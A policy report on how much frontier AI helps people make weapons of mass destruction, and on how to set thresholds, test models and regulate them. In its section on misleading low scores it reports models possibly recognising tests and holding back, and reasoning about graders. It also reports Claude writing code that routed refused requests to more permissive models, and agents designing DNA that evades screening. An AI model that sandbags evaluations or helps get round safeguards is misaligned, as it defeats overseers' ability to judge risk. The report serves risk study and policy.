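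Anterola and colleagues think there are alternative routes to both acquisition and delivery, though they acknowledge that experts disagree about how interchangeable those routes are. They also expect the practical barriers to weaken as laboratories automate and AI agents begin to guide experiments. A low estimate based on today's barriers could soon be out of date.

### Why biology has no agreed number

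Anterola and colleagues propose a definite threshold for cyberattacks. A model crosses it if it completes the whole simulated network attack within 100 million tokens often enough to rule out a success rate of zero. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten.

They found the evidence too thin for a similar threshold in biology. The observed rate of sophisticated biological attacks in modern times is effectively zero. Nobody has data on how often would-be attackers complete every stage of an attack, and the casualty figures are hypothetical. Errors in cybercrime estimates eventually show up in incident reports. Biosecurity experts can estimate each stage carefully, but they have almost no attacks to check their estimates against.

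Existing tests do not make up for the missing data. A good test would cover the whole chain, leave room for better models to score higher, and have support from outside the company that runs it. Anterola and colleagues found none with all three properties. Leading models already score close to the maximum on written questions about planning. A widely used virology test is still hard enough to be informative, but it covers only part of the laboratory work. Anthropic's trials with human participants come closer to covering the chain, but outsiders cannot repeat them.

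Anterola and colleagues outline a future threshold. Experts would estimate a range for how much a model helps at each stage, and a computer would simulate many combinations of values from those ranges. The model might cross the threshold if the chance of a successful attack at least doubled in one simulation out of ten and the improvement came mainly from the practical stages. The doubling is only an example, and the expert estimates do not exist yet.

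A model could also create a risk covered by California's SB 53 without crossing this proposed threshold, because the outline concerns attacks far larger than the law's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on best practice in modelling AI risk. The European code of practice nevertheless tells developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, without defining it. Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of an accident by listing the ways a reactor can fail and assigning a probability to each. Jackson and colleagues argue that this works less well for general-purpose AI, because nobody can list in advance all the ways it might fail or all the settings in which people will use it.

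### Thresholds too loosely worded to judge

Better data would not help if the rule itself were unclear. Anterola and colleagues quote the system card, or testing report, that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. In it, the company wrote of its lower weapons threshold that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes". They take this to mean that Anthropic considers the threshold too loosely specified to judge. The threshold refers to "significantly" helping people with basic technical training, but does not define how much help is significant.

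In September 2026 Anthropic still found it hard to be fully confident whether a model had passed the threshold. It treated Claude Mythos 5.1 as though the model had passed and applied the corresponding safeguards. A company can take this precaution with its own product, but a regulator that had to defend a fine or ban in court would probably need firmer evidence.

The upper threshold was also a problem. Anthropic acknowledged in April that "many models already" gave the kind of help the threshold described, if it was read literally. It rewrote the threshold soon afterwards, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 prints both versions. The old version covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams make exceptionally destructive weapons. Under the new one, a model must be able to replace the scarce human expertise that now limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic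 has in mind the expertise of perhaps hundreds of leading specialists worldwide. It compares the model's help with what the best AI models of 2023 could offer.

Anthropic calls the change a clarification and believes its earlier conclusions would be the same under either version. The new wording is easier to test because it specifies both the expertise and the baseline. But a model that meets the old threshold, read literally, may not meet the new one, so anyone comparing results over time has to check which version applied.

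Vague commitments are common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The scores cover the companies' written policies, and their practice may be better or worse.

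### The threshold exceedance framework

One remedy is to fix the criteria before testing begins. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) specifies who should take part in a study, what kind of attack participants should plan and what result counts as dangerous. Seven of the eleven authors worked on the framework at Amazon.

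The participants are non-experts with a little relevant education. For most subjects, they must have passed at least one college course but not completed a degree in the field. They plan an attack intended to cause at least 100 casualties. The nuclear exercise is an exception and involves acquiring and smuggling nuclear material. A model exceeds the overall threshold only if it meets four conditions:

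- Plans made with the model score higher on at least one measure of quality than plans made with public tools. The difference must be statistically significant and equal to at least 10 per cent of the scale. It must appear both when people use the model from the start and when they use it to improve an existing plan.
- Experts rate at least 10 per cent of the sampled material as equal to teaching from an experienced specialist with a doctorate.
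- More than 70 per cent of the plans made with the model involve some scientific or technical instruction from it.
- Experts' average estimates of the plans' chances of success exceed benchmarks drawn from past attempts by real attackers.

Gupta and colleagues applied these criteria to one pre-release frontier model, which they do not name. They invited more than 7,000 people, and 527 took part. One group planned with an internet search engine and another with the model. A third group used the search engine on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second. Sixty-seven experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model.

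| Type of weapon | Material uplift confirmed | Rated expert-level | Plans with instruction | Estimated chance of delivery | Estimated chance of mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 97.8% | 11% | 11%, above benchmark |
| Biological | No | 19% | 96% | 7% | 2.6% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 96% | 23%, above benchmark | 21%, above benchmark |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 97% | 8% | Not assessed |

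The model met all four conditions only for radiological weapons. After the developers added safeguards through further training and content moderation, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested. It helps to test both ways of using a model because, in at least one domain of the study, help with a new plan and help with an existing plan changed the scores in opposite directions.

A conversation counts as instructional if a single reply contains one instructional keyword and one scientific keyword. Every domain scored at least 96 per cent on this test, so it does little to distinguish dangerous help from ordinary technical conversation. The test for material uplift is much stricter. The study could easily have missed a modest effect, because each group had only 35 to 49 participants and the statistical analysis corrected for many comparisons. A "no" in the table therefore means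 that the study did not confirm material uplift, not that it showed there was none.

The experts also had to judge plans on paper, since nobody could ethically carry them out. Their estimates depend on opinions about the practical stages, where direct evidence is scarcest. The framework excludes skilled participants by design, so it cannot show whether a model has reached the companies' higher thresholds. Gupta and colleagues chose the 10 and 70 per cent cut-offs for teaching and instruction after discussions with experts, and expect testers will need to recalibrate the criteria as models and public tools improve.

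### Thresholds that a trial could confirm

Righetti, writing for the research non-profit GovAI, proposes three capability thresholds that correspond to different obstacles facing a lone attacker. He defines each threshold by the result of a possible study.

A model would qualify as a laboratory coach if a randomised trial showed that it enabled a further 10 per cent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to complete a set virology procedure within three months. It would qualify as an operations coach if it helped such people write attack plans within two weeks that received an average score of 7 out of 9 from judges appointed by the US national security community. It would cross the discovery threshold if a team of experts used it to produce a design that most judges thought likely to cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19.

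These definitions are far more precise than "significantly help" because they specify the people, the task and the pass mark. The laboratory trial would also compare the participants with a control group. An increase of ten percentage points could affect many people, because Righetti estimates that about 20 million people worldwide have such a degree and could afford the equipment, compared with about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology. If a model crossed both coaching thresholds, his central estimate of the number of people able to engineer a virus would rise from 89,000 to 981,000, though almost none of them would want to do so.

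The length of the trial matters because most would-be attackers are impatient. Righetti estimates from case studies and a survey that about half of them give up each time the required effort doubles. A model that helps only people willing to work for two years would therefore add less risk than one that helps people who would otherwise quit after a few months.

A regulator could then use a trial result to estimate expected harm, as in Righetti's calculation for the two coaching thresholds. If a model also crossed the discovery threshold, his estimate would rise from about 14,000 deaths a year to 50,000, with a 90 per cent range from 3,000 to 984,000. The thresholds do not depend on these estimates, so a regulator could adopt the thresholds first and revise the estimates later.

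The pace of model releases is a bigger obstacle. Anthropic published the system cards for Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 less than two months apart, in April and May 2026. A three-month trial of every new model would delay such releases or finish after them. Regulators could reserve long trials for models that do much better than their predecessors on quicker tests, but they would then depend on the quicker tests to decide which models need a long trial.

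### When a low score misleads

A model that refuses to answer test questions can appear to lack knowledge it has. Anthropic found that refusals lowered scores in several of its weapons tests, so it ran many of these tests on an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards. Even this version occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology tasks. An outside tester with access only to the public version may therefore measure the model's safeguards more than its knowledge.

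A model that recognises a test and changes its behaviour is harder to deal with. Anthropic reported hints of such awareness in Claude Opus 4.8, along with a tendency to reason about how graders would score its answers. The effects on its behaviour seemed modest, but the company considered the trend worth watching. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared slightly less helpful than its predecessor in Anthropic's weapons-related trials. Anterola and colleagues suggest that it may have held back because it recognised the test, but the difference could also be a real decline or random variation in a small sample. Researchers can try to suppress a model's internal representations of being in a test and see whether it acts differently, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8.

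Graders also make mistakes. In one automated biosecurity test, Opus 4.8 succeeded in seven cases out of ten, while the generally more capable Mythos Preview succeeded in none. Anthropic attributed the zero mainly to a grading script that wrongly penalised a reasonable approach. Human experts can also disagree. When chemistry experts rated the help they got from Mythos 5.1, two compared it to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it zero out of four, according to Anthropic.

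Developers may also skip the most informative tests. Anthropic ran no trials with human participants for Opus 4.8 because it judged the model no more capable overall than Mythos Preview, which it had already assessed. Yet Opus 4.8 scored higher than Mythos Preview on two of the automated biological tests. Anthropic offered explanations for both results, one of them the faulty script, but a model that is weaker overall can still be better at the one task that matters to an attacker.

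Most of these problems make a low score less reliable than a high one. A model that completes a difficult task under fair conditions has shown that it can do so. If it fails, it may lack the skill, or it may have refused, held back or run out of budget. A regulator could place the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to treat the model as dangerous until good evidence showed otherwise. The leading companies already do something similar when they add safeguards as a precaution.

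### Who should do the testing

Developers currently do most of the testing. They have full access to their models and can test them throughout training, but they lose money if a bad result delays a release. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house, with some contributions from outside evaluators. Internal checks on this testing are often weak, at least in written policies. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 companies they assessed a score of zero for the role of internal audit in their safety policies.

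SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* says that outside evaluators' access varies from company to company, and that developers often decide what the evaluators may examine and have no obligation to act on the findings. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has a stake in this because it designs tests that Anthropic and others use. It proposes that the US government require independent biological evaluations of every model the government buys or deploys, and that developers receive some protection from liability if they submit their models and address the risks. This would give large suppliers a strong reason to cooperate, but would not affect a developer that has no government customers and does not want the protection.

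Reviewers without access to the model have to rely on what the company publishes. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the upper threshold, and pointed out that the evidence depends on labour-intensive tests with human experts. Readers can check whether the reasoning is consistent, but they cannot rerun the tests or see whether different experts would have reached the same conclusion.

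Government testers could bring information that companies lack, such as intelligence about people who have tried to obtain these weapons. Publishing the full results might help an attacker, so Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, which gives different audiences different levels of detail. They also call for independent evaluation and for institutions that can keep risk estimates up to date.

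The outside auditors that the White House accord calls for could do part of this work. To test a biological finding themselves, they would need a version of the model that does not refuse, the right to choose their own tasks, and a pass mark set before they see the results. The accord's planned standards for internal controls could require companies to provide all three.

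## How much does today's AI help people make weapons of mass destruction?

AI can now answer difficult questions about virology better than most virologists, and it lets beginners do biological work on a computer that they could not do alone. Whether it helps anyone make a weapon is less certain. Much of the work of making one happens in a laboratory, and the largest public trial of AI's help with laboratory work found no significant benefit for novices. That trial used models from mid-2025, and much better ones have appeared since. People with some training probably gain more than novices, but no public laboratory trial seems to have measured how much. There is much less evidence on chemical and nuclear weapons.

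### Early experiments

In 2022 Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two colleagues reported that they had made a drug-discovery program reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules it predicted to be toxic. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, still cites the result as a warning. The researchers made none of the molecules. A chemist would have had to find a way to produce each one, and some of the predictions were probably wrong. The experiment showed that ordinary research software is easy to misuse, but not that it could supply a weapon.

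In a 2024 experiment by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, 15 small teams planned a biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with a chatbot as well. Access to a chatbot made no statistically significant difference to the quality of the plans. Gupta and colleagues, who compiled the results of past uplift studies, give a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if chatbots had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 64 per cent of the time. The chatbots were early ones, and their refusals hindered some teams.

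Later researchers often switched off the models' safeguards before testing, and the models improved quickly. Gupta and colleagues list a 2024 trial by Anthropic, with 30 experts and a Claude 3 model, that found no significant uplift. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, participants' scores on a planning exercise were 1.70 times as high with Claude Sonnet 4 as without it, and 2.53 times as high with the stronger Claude Opus 4. A plan that scores two and a half times as high may still fail.

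### What the models know

The best-known measure of virology skill is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio helped develop. Its 322 questions, many with images, cover practical problems in virology laboratories, such as an experiment that has gone wrong. They include methods with dual-use potential but leave out overtly hazardous material. Human experts score about 22 per cent on average.

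In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on a test of questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 without its content filters, and it scored 52 per cent, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58 per cent in September on a slightly updated version of the test. Small changes in how testers run the questions can move a score by a few points, so the exact ranking of the models matters little.

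These scores are strong evidence that models contain knowledge that once took years of laboratory work to learn, but weaker evidence that someone else can use it. A test gives the model a clear question and all the relevant details, while a beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter.

Many older tests have become too easy. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many test questions no longer help distinguish one leading model from another. Recent progress has come mainly on the hard questions, which specialists also consider more relevant to real risks. An average across all questions can therefore hide an important improvement.

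AI models still get many tasks wrong on some newer tests. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, tested 22 combinations of models and software tools on 111 biosecurity tasks. The best combination, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, got 50 per cent right, and the average was 38 per cent. LatchBio excluded refusals from these figures, so the wrong answers were mistakes rather than the result of caution.

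AI agents, which can use software tools and work through several steps, have also reached expert level on some practical computer tasks. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), leading agents matched or beat human experts on a test of designing pieces of DNA, evading the screening that DNA suppliers use, and writing instructions for a laboratory robot. Anthropic reports weaker results on a separate screening test, where Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic doubts that the test can show whether a design would work biologically, and plans to stop using it.

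The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that models could increasingly automate parts of dual-use laboratory work, including designing workable protocols. Its findings agree with the company and non-profit results but predate the strongest models now on sale.

### Novices at a computer

A person working with a model may do better or worse than the model alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study of 57 people with little knowledge of biology. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy and answered written questions over two months. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and most completed one longer computer task each. Novices using AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field. Novices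 using AI also beat experts on most of the tests that had an expert score.

However, the novices did worse than the models did alone. Some presumably asked poor questions or rejected good answers. This is mildly reassuring for now, but it also means a beginner could improve simply by learning to interfere less.

Most studies use the internet as their baseline, but in November 2026 the developer Reflection compared its new model, Beam, with an existing Chinese model, Kimi K3. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices used one of the two models to plan how to reconstruct a virus. Graders checked the plans for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. The trial was too small to give a statistically significant result, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, so it could not establish how much risk Beam added.

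### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Their tasks together modelled how a scientist makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a type commonly used in gene therapy.

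Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI, and let the other 77 also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. The participants worked alone, with no instruction beyond safety training and a session on using AI. They were given goals but no protocols, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items.

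| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell culture task, among people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last of these differences was statistically significant. The main result is based on nine people, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the data from all the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The participants with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and finished the cell culture task about six days sooner.

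By a rough calculation from the trial's completion figures, AI could plausibly have lowered the completion rate by as much as 10 percentage points or raised it by as much as 7. Mid-2025 models therefore probably fell short of the 10-point gain that Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, requires for a model to count as a laboratory coach, though his threshold involves different participants and a longer time limit.

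Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Videos can show a beginner how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to convey in text. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Some readers took the results as proof that a beginner cannot learn laboratory work from a chatbot. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested this by examining the participants' conversations and notebooks. They focused on one task that began with choosing the right pieces of DNA, which takes no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the hands-on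 lab work.

Many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people in the AI group had used both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt, and so could have succeeded. Twelve of them did, a rate of 41 per cent, compared with 21 per cent when all 56 are counted. The models had often given bad advice, especially in response to poorly written questions. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made the same mistakes.

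The higher figure may still overstate how well novices can do in the lab. Those who chose correctly may also have been more careful or skilled, so correcting the others' choices would not necessarily give them the same success rate. But the reanalysis weakens the claim that manual skill alone held the novices back, and it gives good reason to expect that repeating the trial with current models would show more uplift.

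The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to imagine that a future repeat of the laboratory study found fivefold uplift, well above the range that Hong and colleagues estimated. The forecasters associated this result with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. They expected the risk to rise much less than the uplift, presumably because succeeding in a laboratory is only one part of an attack.

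### People who already have training

A trained biologist can ask an AI model more precise questions and recognise a wrong answer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training may therefore gain more than complete novices, and that experts may use AI to work in neighbouring fields. Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview is consistent with this. Biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on a planning exercise with the model and 0.37 with only the internet, but graders considered none of the plans fully viable.

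By June 2026 Anthropic had concluded that Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company still judged that the model could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. In September it reached the same conclusion for Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic's expert testers tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rated how much it helped on a scale from 0 to 4. The biologists gave it a median score of 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in related fields. They rated most of the resulting scenarios as largely feasible. No expert has yet rated any of Anthropic's models as equal to a world-leading specialist.

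Testers found that the model presented guesses as exact figures, made errors of a factor of ten or more, and gave plans that were too optimistic until someone challenged them. Users who knew enough caught these mistakes, while others built on them. This supports the view that AI can help a competent team more than a beginner, although an expert saves less time if they have to check every figure.

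In another exercise, Anthropic asked biologists to design a defence for crops against an engineered fungus, as a harmless substitute for weapons work. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, three consisted of general microbiologists, and all five had help from AI experts. The specialist teams did slightly better on average, but one general team beat a specialist team on every measure, and the graders could not reliably tell which teams had specialists. Seven of the nine participants who were asked thought the task would have been impossible without the AI model. Five teams are too few to measure the effect precisely, but the results suggest that AI can make up for much of a team's lack of specialist knowledge.

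Tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 gave similar results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's system card, in which graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged whether an idea was new. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably did not cross Anthropic's higher threshold, but asks what score would have led the company to decide otherwise.

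OpenAI similarly kept GPT-6 Astra at its High level for biological and chemical risk rather than moving it to Critical, according to the technology site Notebookcheck. SecureBio's experts, who spent about 22 hours talking to the earlier GPT-5.5, were most worried about experts using it. The model usually withheld practical instructions, which limits its value to a beginner, but an experienced scientist may need only a good idea about which problem to solve next.

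### Viruses that AI designed

Biological design tools can propose genetic sequences that do not exist in nature. In September 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported the first complete, working virus genomes designed with such tools. They used Evo, a family of models trained on DNA much as chatbots are trained on text. The viruses were bacteriophages, which infect bacteria. Doctors hope to use such viruses against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

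The researchers started from a well-studied bacteriophage with only 11 genes. They used the models to generate new, similar genomes, filtered the results and tested about 300 of them in the laboratory. Sixteen produced working viruses, some of which grew faster than the original. A mixture of the new viruses overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the original.

This was a real advance on the 2022 experiment because the designs were built and tested. It does not show that AI can design a virus that infects people. Such a virus would have to enter human cells, survive the immune system and, to cause an epidemic, spread from person to person. No test in a laboratory dish covers all of this. The team also started from a natural virus, used expert judgement to choose which designs to try, and could test hundreds of failed designs safely and quickly.

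Evo's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data as a precaution, so the result is weak evidence of how well a model trained on such viruses would perform. This precaution covers only models whose developers choose to take it, which is one reason governments may want separate rules for biological design tools.

### Five cases from Anthropic

Trials measure what people could do with AI, but not whether anyone tries to misuse it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic believes no company had previously published such evidence about its own platform.

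| Subject | What the user wanted | What Claude supplied | What Anthropic's classifiers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | A grant application for research on making the virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Nothing on the application; later, editing of research papers and computer code for the platform behind the request | Every exchange about the application |
| Avian influenza | Weeks of help with research on how the virus adapts to mammals | Mainly data analysis, study planning and editing | Use of the stronger models, which left the researcher with two weak ones |
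| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | A grant application on how these viruses disable immune defences | A complete draft in about an hour, including the hypothesis and study design | Nothing |
| Venoms | A catalogue of animal toxins and software to optimise them | Help with both | Very little |
| Other toxins | Computer redesign of toxins, and progress reports for a national programme | Help with both | Very little |

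The chikungunya request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, some at military institutions, in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days. The platform's developers then set it up to use more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for this, because the developers described it as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

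Anthropic judged that Claude's contribution to the influenza research was limited and mostly clerical. The help with the orthopoxvirus application was much more substantial and came from Claude Opus 5, one of the company's strong models. Classifiers let this work through because it aimed to weaken a virus by removing a gene, but the same knowledge might help someone preserve or strengthen that gene's effect.

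Anthropic could not establish that any of the researchers wanted to make a weapon, and does not accuse them of this. All five cases have plausible peaceful purposes. Research on influenza in mammals can help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain, and venom research can lead to painkillers. In the last case, the user asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. This is suspicious, but a scientist might hide details to protect unpublished work or follow an employer's rules.

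Even researchers may not know what their work will be used for. Most scientists in Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, believed that their research was basic or defensive. An AI company that sees only a user's messages knows even less about what happens to the results. If users hide their location, that adds little evidence of hostile intent, because anyone in a blocked country has to do so to use Claude.

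Anthropic also describes the cases as notable examples rather than typical misuse. A 30-day search of activity linked to adversarial state institutions found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders cannot check its suspicions. The company does not regard the cases as evidence that a biological attack with Claude's help is imminent, but they do show that trained scientists in state-backed research want to use leading models and that some will work around restrictions to get them.

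Anthropic concludes that filters alone cannot separate dangerous from useful biology and that companies should offer the most advanced capabilities only to vetted users. A private company would then decide which scientists deserve access. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reported that John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, objected to AI companies making such value judgements without democratic oversight.

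### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

Toxic chemicals do not reproduce, so an attacker who wants to kill many people needs a large quantity and an effective way to spread it. Governments also control many of the ingredients. Knowledge is only part of what an attacker needs, and chemists have known how to make effective nerve agents for decades. New molecules like those in the 2022 experiment might not be on a list of banned substances, but an attacker would still need equipment, ingredients and a way to handle them safely.

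Aum Shinrikyo shows how much these practical problems matter. The cult recruited trained chemists, built its own plant and released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring many more. The attack was terrible, but it did much less harm than might be expected from a group with its money and ambitions.

Recent evidence on how much AI helps people make chemical weapons is sparse and inconsistent. Gupta and colleagues could not confirm that it helps materially. Anthropic's three chemists disagreed about how useful Mythos 5.1 was, and with so few testers, one sceptic can change the overall impression.

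Materials are an even bigger obstacle to building nuclear weapons. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large industrial facilities that are expensive and hard to hide. The basic physics has been public for decades, but no terrorist group is known to have built a nuclear weapon. A chatbot that explains the physics well therefore removes only a fairly small obstacle. AI could help a state with engineering or simulation, but there is little public evidence on how much.

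A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. It requires no enrichment, and hospitals and industry already use radioactive sources. This may partly explain why Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. Such a weapon would usually kill far fewer people than a nuclear bomb, although the contamination and panic could be severe.

### How long will practical barriers last?

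Sceptics can also point to Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme. The cult had money, trained biologists and several years, and it tried to attack people with anthrax and botulinum toxin, but as far as investigators could establish, these attacks killed no one. Besides making a dangerous agent, an attacker has to produce enough of it, find out whether it works and keep it effective during delivery. Realistic tests risk exposing the plot or infecting the people who run them.

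The trial results fit this view reasonably well. AI raises scores most on written and computer tasks and less on laboratory work. Nobody has shown that it helps with production, testing or delivery in practice. MIT Technology Review reports that many scientists think existing precautions are sufficient.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) disagree in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people acquire through experience and find hard to put into words. Jia and colleagues, who have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational skills of the kind many students learn every year. On this view, inexperience may slow an attacker down but is a poor basis for security policy.

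Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further and argue that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Their evidence is examples of guidance that models gave. These show that accurate advice is available, which uplift requires, but only a trial can show how often people manage to follow it. A later trial by Hong and colleagues found that beginners using the models of that time usually could not follow it.

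Laboratory automation could reduce the need for manual skill. In the ABC-Bench study, OpenAI's o4-mini model wrote the instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which successfully joined pieces of DNA. This was one routine step in a laboratory that people had already set up and supplied. It still matters because handling small amounts of liquid precisely is one of the skills that the novices in the 2025 trial had to learn first.

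A laboratory robot can repeat a procedure without getting tired or contaminating a sample, but it does not obtain restricted materials or show whether a weapon would work outside the laboratory. Delivery might matter less for a contagious virus, since infected people would spread it. This is why biosecurity specialists worry more about robots and better laboratory advice than past attacks alone would suggest. Aum Shinrikyo's failure shows how hard the work was for one group in the 1990s, but it does not show that the work will stay that hard.

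## Does usefulness for weapons justify strict control or a ban?

A model's usefulness for weapons is a good reason to control it. How strict the controls should be depends on how much danger the model adds beyond what is already available, which nobody can measure well. The evidence so far supports safeguards and limiting the strongest biological capabilities to vetted users, because these measures would do relatively little harm if the fears prove exaggerated. A ban on building such models is much harder to justify, since it would also sacrifice their medical benefits. A ban on publishing model weights is easier to justify, but a country that acts alone would gain only a few months from it.

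### From disclosure to a ban

The measures under discussion differ in what they demand and in how much evidence of danger their defenders want first.

| Measure | What it requires | Evidence of danger that defenders want |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers publish safety plans and test results | None about the particular model, only that models of its kind could be dangerous |
| Safeguards | Developers filter answers, monitor use and protect the weights | Enough that they cannot rule out serious help with a weapon |
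| Vetted access | Users prove who they are before using the most sensitive capabilities | Signs that a capability would help attackers as well as scientists |
| Licensing | Developers obtain approval before release | Little about the particular model, because the developer has to show that it is safe |
| Ban on releasing weights | Developers keep the model on servers they control | Serious danger that nobody could contain after release |
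| Ban on building | Nobody trains the system | For some, a danger too great under any form of access; for others, any weapons uplift |

Disclosure requirements restrict nothing, so they need the least evidence to justify them, but critics think they achieve too little. ARI, an American advocacy group, points out that California's SB 53 gives the state no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, and no emergency powers. Governor Newsom, who signed the law, said it "does a little, not enough".

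Supporters of vetted access want it in place before there is proof that a model can produce a working weapon. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes a RAND report that recommends nine measures, including controls on the biological data and tools most open to misuse. The RAND report's lead author, Steph Guerra, believes that AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds, but she still wants tiered access so that only legitimate scientists get the riskiest data.

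*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) would extend this idea to all AI. Models for education would have limited abilities and open weights. Researchers and businesses could use stronger models under conditions that tighten as the models improve, and only vetted organisations could use the most capable ones. A model's tier would depend on whichever of four factors was most worrying: its capability, its autonomy, the field it serves or its intended use. A model specialised in biological design could therefore face tighter rules than a more capable general chatbot.

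According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it in December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest and would require approval before any release of an advanced model. Licensing of this kind shifts the burden of proof to the developer. A milder proposal, from July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (*AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, Roll Call, 2026).

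A US licensing rule for foreign users has already cut off Americans too. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026).

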